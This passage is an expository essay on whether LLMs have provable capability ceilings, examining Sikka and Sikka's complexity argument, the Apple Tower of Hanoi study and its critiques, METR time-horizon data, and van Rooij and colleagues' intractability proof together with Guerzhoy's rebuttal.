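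The paper also contains a measurement that doesn't fit its formula. Sikka and Sikka ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on prompts of 17 tokens, and counted 109,243,372,873 FLOP regardless of what the prompt was. That is about 6.4 billion FLOP per token, or two FLOP for each of 3.2 billion weights, which matches the "3B" in the model's name. Even if $d$ were 10,000, $17^2 \cdot d$ would be only 2.9 million per layer, or 145 million for a model with 50 layers, which is about 0.1 per cent of the measured total. For short prompts, nearly all the compute comes from the weights, and hardly any from the term Sikka and Sikka kept in their formula.

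An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore takes nearly 600 times as much compute as the measured pass. But the model uses as much compute to produce the word "the" as to produce a token that completes a difficult deduction, so its FLOP count is a poor guide to which tasks it can do. Comparing that count with the number of operations in an algorithm can make the model seem either more or less capable than it is.

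### Lists and matrices

There are 1,048,576 strings of length 20 made from two tokens, and writing them all out takes about 21 million tokens. For strings of length 100 there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, which no computer could print. The task is slow on any machine because the output is long. An LLM runs once for each token it writes, so its total compute also grows with the length of the list. Each string depends only on the previous one, so the LLM doesn't need access to the whole list.

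Sikka and Sikka say that an LLM also can't do variants of this task, such as stating how many strings of length $k$ there are. But the answer is $n^k$, which takes few steps to calculate. For example, a model can calculate $2^{100}$ in eight multiplications by repeated squaring.

The matrix example fails for a different reason. Two $n \times n$ matrices contain $2n^2$ numbers, and each number takes up at least one token, so a prompt that contains the matrices has $N \geq 2n^2$. Therefore

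$$N^2 \geq 4n^4 > n^3.$$

For $n = 100$, schoolbook multiplication takes a million multiplications, while the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, so $N^2$ is at least 400 million even before we multiply by $d$. The task therefore takes far less computation than the single pass it is supposed to exceed. A context window of a million tokens has room for two matrices with up to 707 rows each, and at every size up to that limit, one pass takes more computation than the multiplication. Sikka and Sikka write that the model will fail once the dimensions of the matrices exceed the size of its vocabulary, but they don't explain why the vocabulary matters, and a model can write a number that is not in its vocabulary by using several tokens.

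Someone could shorten the prompt by describing the matrices with a rule, such as "the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $i + 2j$". The model would still have to write the $n^2$ entries of the product, using at least one pass for each, so its total compute would again grow with the size of the task.

The condition in Theorem 1 is also too weak to support its conclusion. Since $n < N$, a task with $n^3$ operations can exceed $N^2 \cdot d$ only if $n$ is greater than $d$. If $d$ is 3,000 and $n$ is 1,000, the task takes a billion operations, and a single pass takes more than three billion by the paper's formula. The argument then doesn't imply that the model will hallucinate. The theorem would not follow even for larger $n$, because a model that can't complete a calculation can respond that it can't. Sikka and Sikka also use "hallucination" more broadly than most people do, to include correct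 answers reached by an incorrect method.

### Checking another agent's work

The claim about checking is more interesting, since companies often use one agent to review another's work. Sikka and Sikka argue that if a task takes $n^3$ operations or more, any reliable check takes at least as long. But their own example, matrix multiplication, is a counterexample. A method Rūsiņš Freivalds described in 1977 tests whether $AB = C$ for $n \times n$ matrices by picking a random list $x$ of zeros and ones and comparing $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$. This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong matrix has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 tests, each with a new $x$. For $n = 1{,}000$, the 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

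Many other answers are easier to check than to find. Factorising 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that it equals $83 \times 97$ takes only one multiplication. The commenter hwayne also makes this point, citing problems in NP for which the best known methods take exponential time.

However, this reply doesn't work for the travelling-salesman example. We can check that a route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres by adding up its legs, but to check that it is the shortest possible, we also need to establish that no other route is shorter. No known method can always do this in polynomial time, and if P differs from NP, none exists.

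Sikka and Sikka also say that the check requires comparing the route with all $(n-1)!/2$ possible routes, provided the checker uses no precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations. For 20 cities that is about $6 \times 10^{16}$ routes. But an exact method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 uses none of those aids and needs far fewer operations. Many routes share the same beginning, so the method can rule them out together by discarding that beginning. Suppose a traveller starts in city 1, visits cities 2 and 3 in some order, and arrives in city 4. Whatever comes next, only the shorter of 1–2–3–4 and 1–3–2–4 can be part of the shortest route, so the method discards the other.

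In general, let $L(S, j)$ be the length of the shortest path that starts in city 1, visits every city in the set $S$ and ends in city $j$, and let $c_{ij}$ be the distance between cities $i$ and $j$. Then

$$L(S, j) = \min_{i \in S \setminus \{j\}} \left[\, L(S \setminus \{j\}, i) + c_{ij} \,\right].$$

The method fills in a table of these lengths, starting with the smallest sets. There are at most $2^n$ sets, $n$ final cities for each set and $n$ options to compare for each entry, so the method takes at most about $n^2 2^n$ operations.

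| Cities | Routes to compare by brute force | Operations with Held–Karp |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | about $10^5$ |
| 20 | $6.1 \times 10^{16}$ | $4.2 \times 10^8$ |
| 40 | $1.0 \times 10^{46}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 60 | $6.9 \times 10^{79}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{21}$ |

At a billion operations per second, Held–Karp takes less than half a second for 20 cities, while brute force takes nearly two years, even if comparing a whole route counts as one operation. Held–Karp's running time still grows exponentially, to about 20 days for 40 cities and more than 100,000 years for 60. Researchers have solved instances with tens of thousands of cities by using solvers that rule out whole groups of routes with bounds. Each algorithm has the same limits whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent runs it.

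### Calling a solver

Even 420 million operations are too many for a language model to write out. At one token per operation, the text would be about 400 times as long as a context window of a million tokens, and the small Llama model would use about $2.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to generate it. But an agent that can run code can instead write the Held–Karp method as a program of a few hundred tokens and have an ordinary processor execute it. An agent checking another agent's route can do the same.

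Theorem 1 covers "LLM-based agents", and the paper's examples include systems that buy products, book hotels and manage industrial equipment. These systems must call outside software to act, and a limit based on the model's own operations excludes what that software computes.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, analyse this difference in terms of tokens. A Python loop that checks every number up to 10 million takes a few dozen tokens, and it stays about the same length however high the limit. Writing out the same check in words takes at least 10 million tokens. To compare models with and without tools, Lin and Xu fix a token budget $B$, which covers the prompt, the model's own text, and all tool inputs and outputs. They call a strategy feasible if the model has some way to carry it out within $B$ tokens.

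Their theorem states that a model with tools can feasibly use every strategy that a text-only model can, and some that it can't. The first half holds because the model can leave its tools unused. For the second half, they choose a problem so large that writing out the steps exceeds the budget $B$, while a short program still fits. As worded, the theorem says that one problem size works for every budget. But they choose the size after the budget, so the proof only shows that each budget is too small for some text-only calculation.

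The location of the data also affects whether a model can write a program with a constant amount of compute. Lin and Xu give the example of solving 1,000 linear equations with a single call to a numerical library. The equations have a million coefficients, so the call is short only if the program can read them from a file. If the coefficients have to pass through the model's context, they use up the budget before the calculation begins.

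Another of their proofs concerns a random oracle, an idealised black box that returns an unpredictable string of $m$ bits for each input. A model that can query the box gets the right string every time, while a text-only model has to guess and succeeds with probability $2^{-m}$. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 behave much like random oracles, but their algorithms are public, so a text-only model could in principle work through the steps. The obstacle is usually the number of tokens this would take.

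In experiments on competition mathematics, Lin and Xu found that a model with a Python interpreter clearly outperformed a text-only model when each had several attempts at a problem. The advantage appeared both on problems with heavy calculation and on those that mainly required abstract insight.

A tool only helps if the model uses it at the right time and writes a correct program. Financial Express raises the concern that a model that can't tell when it has reached its limit may not know when to use a calculator. This is a reasonable concern about today's agents, but the time-hierarchy theorem has no bearing on it. Researchers have to test agents to find out how often they make this mistake.

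### What a fixed budget does limit

Sikka and Sikka also consider reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They plan a more rigorous analysis in later work, but they doubt that the extra tokens help, for two reasons. First, each token still comes from the same basic operation, and a single step of a task may be too complex for that operation. Second, the token budget is far smaller than many tasks require. They cite experiments by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of a puzzle.

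The argument about the basic operation applies only to tasks that don't break down into small enough steps. The steps of ordinary algorithms are small enough. For example, each step of Held–Karp adds two numbers and compares the result with a third.

The argument about the token limit is much stronger. A text-only model that may write at most $T$ tokens can't write out a calculation with more than $T$ steps, so it will fail unless it finds a shortcut. The time-hierarchy theorem does apply here. If the model is fixed and its token limit is some power of the input length, its total running time has a polynomial bound, and the theorem guarantees that there are problems it can't solve. The same is true of any computer program with a comparable time limit. A larger token limit makes more problems solvable.

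Sikka and Sikka concede that several LLMs working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This is hard to reconcile with their claims about agents. Ten models that each run once use about as many operations as one model that runs ten times, so a limit based on counting operations can't apply to one case and not the other. Futurism reports that Vishal Sikka made a broader concession to WIRED, saying that the limit applies to a "pure LLM" and that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations".

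To estimate realistically what an agent can do within a budget, we have to count all its calls and everything that happens between them. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, develop a theory that holds the model fixed and counts its calls, the tokens it reads and writes, the transfers between its context and an external memory, and its use of tools and checks. They find that the same model can need very different amounts of these resources depending on the program that calls it. For example, suppose a task has $n$ sequential steps, and each produces a $b$-token result that the next one needs. If the program passes on only the latest result, the model reads a number of tokens proportional to $nb$. If it passes on the whole history each time, the number is proportional to $n^2b$. With 1,000 steps and 100-token results, the model reads roughly 100,000 tokens in the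 first case and 50 million in the second.

The type of memory matters too. Suppose a table has a million entries, each giving the position of another entry, and an agent has to follow 1,000 of these references. The agent needs 1,000 reads if its memory can jump to any position. If it must scroll through the table one entry at a time, a bound that Zhao and colleagues prove implies that it needs at least 11 million moves on average.

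They also study models that sometimes make mistakes, using a family of tasks they constructed in which an early error ruins the result and nothing later reveals it. Without checks, the number of calls has to grow in proportion to $n \log n$ for a fixed chance of failure, because the model must repeat each step often enough that an error at any of the $n$ steps is unlikely. With a perfect check after each step, the number of calls grows only in proportion to $n$. In an experiment with chains of mathematics problems, GPT-6 Astra read far fewer tokens when it solved a whole chain in one call than when it used a separate call for each step, but it was less reliable.

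## When accuracy falls on larger problems, has a ceiling been found?

Researchers also look for limits by experiment, giving models larger and larger versions of a problem until accuracy collapses. The Apple experiments that Sikka and Sikka cite are the best-known example. Most of these experiments keep the model and its token limit fixed while the problem grows, so they find the size at which a particular model fails under a particular token limit. To find evidence of a capability ceiling, researchers would also have to raise the token limit and see no improvement.

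### Training on small problems, testing on larger ones

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks that break down into steps. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was a logic puzzle that involved working out from clues who lives in which house and which pet each person owns. The third was choosing numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without choosing any two that are next to each other in the list. From the list 3, 5, 4, 1, the best choice is 3 and 4.

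Accuracy was close to perfect on the smallest problems and fell to nearly zero on the largest. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions had the same result.

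They also trained the model for longer, in case it would learn the general method late in training. They went through the multiplication data 60 times, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement on larger numbers. This test bears more directly on a ceiling than their others, because it increases compute while the problems stay the same. But it covers one model and one task, and repeating small examples is only one way to use more compute.

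They argue that the models match patterns from training and don't learn the method. For example, the last digit of 347 × 286 is the last digit of 7 × 6, so a model can get it right without doing the whole multiplication. They also conclude that generating one token at a time is a fundamental obstacle that writing out the steps can't remove. The experiments don't support such a general claim. Li and colleagues' theorem implies that some transformers can multiply correctly with a chain of thought, so the failure concerns what GPT-3 learned from these examples.

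### Collapse at eight disks

In June 2025, Apple released a similar study of reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could vary. The most discussed is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of $n$ disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must first move the other $n-1$ disks to the spare peg, and later move them all again. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives

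$$2^n - 1$$

moves in total. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and 15 take 32,767.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. They let Claude and DeepSeek write up to 64,000 tokens and checked every move with a simulator. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and was close to zero on larger puzzles. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had most of their token budget left.

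In another experiment, the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle, so the model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues took their results as a sign of an inherent limit on how far reasoning models can use more inference compute.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw the study as support for an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he concedes that many people also fail with eight disks, but argues that we build computers to be more reliable than people. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead researchers, told him that the experiment with the supplied algorithm mattered more than the failure to solve the puzzle.

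### Were the puzzles fair?

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote, Lawsen (2025) attributed the collapse mainly to the design of the tests. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the comment as an error-ridden joke and said Lawsen had acknowledged this. Lawsen's main objections are still worth checking because they rest on arithmetic and a known result about one of the puzzles.

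One objection is that some solutions don't fit into the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks takes 328,000 tokens, and 12 disks is the most that fits. This invalidates the tests with more than 12 disks, which Shojaee and colleagues later removed. But a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that they stopped before they had to, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can explain an incomplete list of moves but not wrong moves near the start, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

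Two later experiments also count against output length as the main cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no answer reached. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position of the disks. It still had difficulty at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had difficulty from four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth.

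The objection to the river-crossing puzzle is stronger. In it, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. A three-person boat cannot get more than five pairs across. Apple's original tests included these unsolvable cases and counted them as failures. The revised study stops at five pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

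Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested only solvable cases. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large case is easy because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings, but they all follow the same pattern, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

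Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen calls this test preliminary because it had too few trials. The test shows that the models can state the algorithm, which is widely available online, but not that they can carry out its steps without running code. An agent that can run code doesn't need to carry out the steps itself. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they excluded tools to test the models' own reasoning. Their result therefore applies to models that work only in text.

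### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before, and one mistake ruins the result. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. The number of steps it can complete with success rate $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a 50 per cent success rate, this gives 69 steps when $p$ is 99 per cent and 693 steps when $p$ is 99.9 per cent. The same formula gives the following chances of a complete solution to the Tower of Hanoi.

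| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

A model that gets 99 per cent of moves right would solve the nine-disk puzzle 0.6 per cent of the time, so 25 attempts would probably all fail, giving a measured accuracy of zero, even though the model does not change between five disks and nine. If its error rate fell to a tenth of its current value, accuracy would collapse about three disks later. A collapse at eight disks therefore indicates how reliable a model is today, and under the formula greater reliability would help at any size.

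The formula doesn't fully explain Apple's results, however. If the error rate per move were the same at every size, the first mistake should come at about the same point in large puzzles. But Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks and fewer than 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, though a model can make mistakes without it.

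In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how the error rate changes over a long task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The model didn't need to plan anything or know any facts. Without a chain of thought, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of the totals right.

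To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the models made next. Larger models had this problem too, but versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The constant-error formula therefore overestimated the accuracy of the models without reasoning, but the rising error rate was not a permanent feature of transformers.

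Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single response with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without a chain of thought, no model managed more than six, not even Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, Gemini's 120 steps correspond to an accuracy of 99.81 per cent per step, and GPT-5's 2,176 to 99.99 per cent. This difference would be hard to detect on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task 18 times as long. They caution that doing well on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

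The performance of models from 2026 also depends on how people run them. *Think Fast* (2026) found that the best models can reliably follow only five or six linked steps without a chain of thought. On *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3 per cent of puzzles when it answered directly, 27.3 per cent with reasoning, and 30 per cent as an agent without extended reasoning. These puzzle scores are imprecise because timeouts and other technical failures affected up to half the runs in some settings.

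Repeating each step and taking a vote also reduces errors. If three independent calls are each right 99 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. This raises the 50 per cent length from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times the compute. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At 99.99 per cent accuracy per move, the chance of success would have been about $10^{-46}$. The method needs a task that people can divide into small steps in advance, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of the calls share. Voting helped only slightly in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, where models voted on an answer that combined many steps.

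### From steps to hours of work

Most work doesn't consist of identical steps, so METR, which tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, this horizon had doubled about every 207 days. The horizon at 80 per cent success was four to six times shorter.

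The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the error formula also explains these data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is its 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that was 59 minutes, so it should complete a task of twice that length 25 per cent of the time. The model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15.

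People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. They succeeded about 50 per cent of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, that would fall to 0.4 per cent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 per cent. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25 per cent, which comes from halving the success rate each time the length doubles.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve mixes people of different ability.

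Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible formula to METR's data,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}.$$

If $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if $\kappa$ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. $\kappa$ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this evidence in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant rate.

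The change raises agents' predicted success rate on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. With $\kappa = 0.6$, an agent with a one-hour horizon is predicted to complete a two-hour task 35 per cent of the time instead of 25. But the length of task it can complete with 99 per cent reliability falls from 52 seconds to 3 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long. The existing data can't show which curve is right, so nobody knows how long a task these agents can complete with high reliability.

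*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't establish a falling failure rate. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes, and the failure rate is constant within each task. The average success rate drops from 75 to 62 per cent between 10 and 20 minutes, but only from 47 to 44 per cent between 100 and 200 minutes. The decline slows because only the easier tasks still contribute successes, not because the agent becomes more reliable over time.

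Running the same task several times helps to separate these explanations. Two runs should both succeed a quarter of the time if an agent has a 50 per cent chance on every task of a given length, but half the time if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Zhao used this idea to reanalyse METR's data. For five leading models in an earlier release, the results count against a constant or falling failure rate, while in the latest release they depend on how METR obtained the human times. The analysis assumes that runs are independent and that a long task is like a short one that continues longer. Zhao points out that the pattern could also arise because human time is a poor measure of difficulty. It is therefore unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

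METR's later measurements show how quickly the point of failure has moved. Its "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) gives 50 per cent horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model on its chart, and said that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

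The tasks also differ from much real work. A program can score all of them, they don't involve other agents, and they put little pressure on resources. Other ways of analysing the same data change the results considerably. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length shifts the 80 per cent horizon by about a factor of ten.

### Research mathematics in 2026

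A mathematical proof can run to many pages, and one wrong step can invalidate it. But its writer can check the steps and repair mistakes, a possibility the error formula excludes. According to QbitAI, the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5 per cent in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since nearly completed the corrected version of the benchmark.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, discusses two of them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). One result is the first construction of a non-sofic group, which is a group that permutations of finite sets can't approximate. The other is that if every pair of points is joined by a line in one of $k$ colours, the number of points needed to force a triangle of a single colour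 grows faster than exponentially in $k$. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see the second problem solved in his lifetime.

Gowers calls the results extraordinarily impressive but doesn't think LLMs are better than people at every aspect of mathematics, because if they were, they are fast enough that they would have produced many more results. He notes that almost all of the most famous problems they have solved involved finding a counterexample.

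A company's announcement or a favourable blog post is weaker evidence than a proof that others have checked. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released", many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For those, mathematicians mainly need to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

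## Has learning human-level ability been proved intractable?

Training a model is a search for good weights. Theorems about transformers show which tasks some setting of the weights can perform, but not how long it takes to find that setting. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that the search is infeasible for human-level ability. They conclude that machine learning won't produce anything like a human mind in the next few decades, and that systems that seem human-like are "decoys". The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) this way. A lecture report in Neerlandistiek (2024) gives a more cautious version, in which learning a model of human cognition from examples is hard "without additional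 assumptions on the class of models".

### Hard problems with easy instances

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size $n$. The class P contains the yes/no problems with such a method, and NP contains those for which a proposed solution is quick to check. In sudoku, for example, finding a solution can take many attempts, but checking one is quick (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same.

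Suppose a host's guest list has to follow rules such as "Ana comes or Ben comes" and "Ana stays away or Carla comes". Each rule uses "or" to join statements that a particular guest comes or stays away. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether any list obeys all the rules. With 100 possible guests there are about $10^{30}$ lists, and no known method is fast for every set of rules.

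A reduction translates one problem into another. We can translate a sudoku into SAT with 729 statements of the form "the cell in row $r$ and column $c$ contains the digit $d$", so a fast method for SAT would also solve sudokus quickly. We can also use reductions to prove that a problem is hard. If there is no fast method for sudokus on arbitrarily large grids, there can't be one for SAT either. A problem is NP-hard if we can translate every problem in NP into it efficiently, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT is NP-complete, so it has a polynomial-time method only if P equals NP.

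But many instances of SAT are easy. If no rule contains more than two statements, the problem is called 2-SAT, and we can solve it by following consequences. Suppose the host adds the rules "Carla stays away or Dan comes" and "Dan stays away or Ana stays away". Inviting Ana then means inviting Carla, which means inviting Dan, which means Ana can't come. So Ana must stay away, and Ben has to come.

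In general, we pick a guest, assume they come, and follow what this forces. If it leads to a contradiction, we assume they stay away, and if that also fails, no guest list satisfies the rules. If there is no contradiction, we never have to reconsider the choice, because the choice and its consequences satisfy every rule they affect. For 100 guests, this takes at most 200 chains of consequences. When a rule has three statements, ruling out one still leaves a choice between the other two, and these choices can multiply.

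### The Ingenia Theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. The engineer can collect error-free, unbiased examples of situations and what people do in them, and can use any present or future learning method. Each situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits, and each behaviour is a bit string of fixed length. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours people might show in $s$. Situations and behaviours follow a distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

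The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most $K$ bits for an algorithm $A$. With probability at least $\delta(n)$, the search has to produce an algorithm that responds acceptably to new situations at a rate of at least

$$q + \varepsilon(n),$$

where $q$, the number of acceptable behaviours divided by the number of possible ones, is the success rate of random guessing. Both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ can be small, as long as they shrink no faster than some power of $1/n$. For example, suppose $\varepsilon$ is $1/n^2$ and half of all behaviours are acceptable in each situation. With $n = 100$, the algorithm then needs to be right only 50.01 per cent of the time, and most attempts to find it may fail.

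Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so a program with human-level ability exists. Their proof works even if every candidate program runs in polynomial time, which means any difficulty is in finding the program, not in running it.

To show that this is hard, they use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example is a string of $n$ bits with a yes/no label, and we know in advance that one of two things is true:

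1. Some efficient program of at most $k$ bits always predicts the label correctly.
2. No program of at most $k$ bits is right with probability greater than $\tfrac12 + 2^{-n^{1-\gamma}}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = \tfrac12$, the largest possible advantage over guessing in case 2 is about $10^{-30}$. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, even though they are almost as different as they can be. Labels produced by a short program can look random to anyone who doesn't know the program.

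Now suppose that some fast method $M$ solves AI-by-Learning. We can use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give $M$ the examples, with $K = k$ and with "yes" and "no" as the only two behaviours.
2. Test the program it finds on new examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program is clearly better than guessing, answer that case 1 is true. Otherwise, answer that case 2 is true.

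In case 2 there is no good program to find. In case 1, each run of $M$ finds one with probability at least $\delta(n)$. If that probability is 1 per cent, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is about 0.00004. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance that is almost always correct. Under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, even randomised ones, $M$ can't exist.

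Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would not establish a capability ceiling. Ingenia could try every program of up to $K$ bits and keep the best, although this takes about $2^K$ trials, which is hopeless for a program of even a few hundred bits. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human-level AI is possible in principle, but claim that learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data for situations of realistic complexity.

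We can't work out from NP-hardness alone the input size at which computation becomes infeasible. A method that takes $1.0001^n$ steps is exponential, but it needs only about 22,000 steps for $n = 100{,}000$. For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ it needs more than $10^{43}$. We would need to know the actual growth rate to find out whether real situations are small enough to be feasible.

### Human behaviour or any behaviour

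A more basic problem with the proof, which Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that $\mathcal{D}$ has two meanings. In van Rooij and colleagues' description of Ingenia's task, it is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it is the distribution of the examples given to the learning method, which come from Perfect-vs-Chance and may have nothing to do with human behaviour. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on those examples, in which case the reduction doesn't work.

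The appendix avoids this by assuming a method that works "regardless of the distribution". The proof is then valid, but it only shows that no fast method can learn every efficiently computable rule from examples. Guerzhoy notes that this has been well known, at least in outline, since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. It means that each fast learner fails on some distribution, but van Rooij and colleagues need the much stronger claim that every fast learner fails on human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares this to calling a particular SAT instance intractable because SAT is NP-complete, without checking whether it is a 2-SAT instance.

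The same proof would also show that learning to recognise images is intractable, yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 2012. The proof uses no fact about human behaviour, so replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout leaves the mathematics unchanged.

Guerzhoy's simpler example is the task of learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy for images of any size, because the learner only has to find one cut-off, but the proof would apply to it just as well. The example therefore avoids the objection that ImageNet images have a fixed size, while the theorem concerns what happens as $n$ grows.

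The low bar for success is another reason to doubt that human behaviour is a hard case. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems don't meet this bar. But if behaviours are written replies, random guessing does extremely badly. There are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ strings of 20 letters and spaces. Even if a million of them would be acceptable in a given conversation, a random string is acceptable with a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-23}$. A program that always replies "I am not sure" does far better even if that reply is acceptable in only one conversation in a thousand. By this standard, human behaviour is easy to learn, although nobody would call the program human-like.

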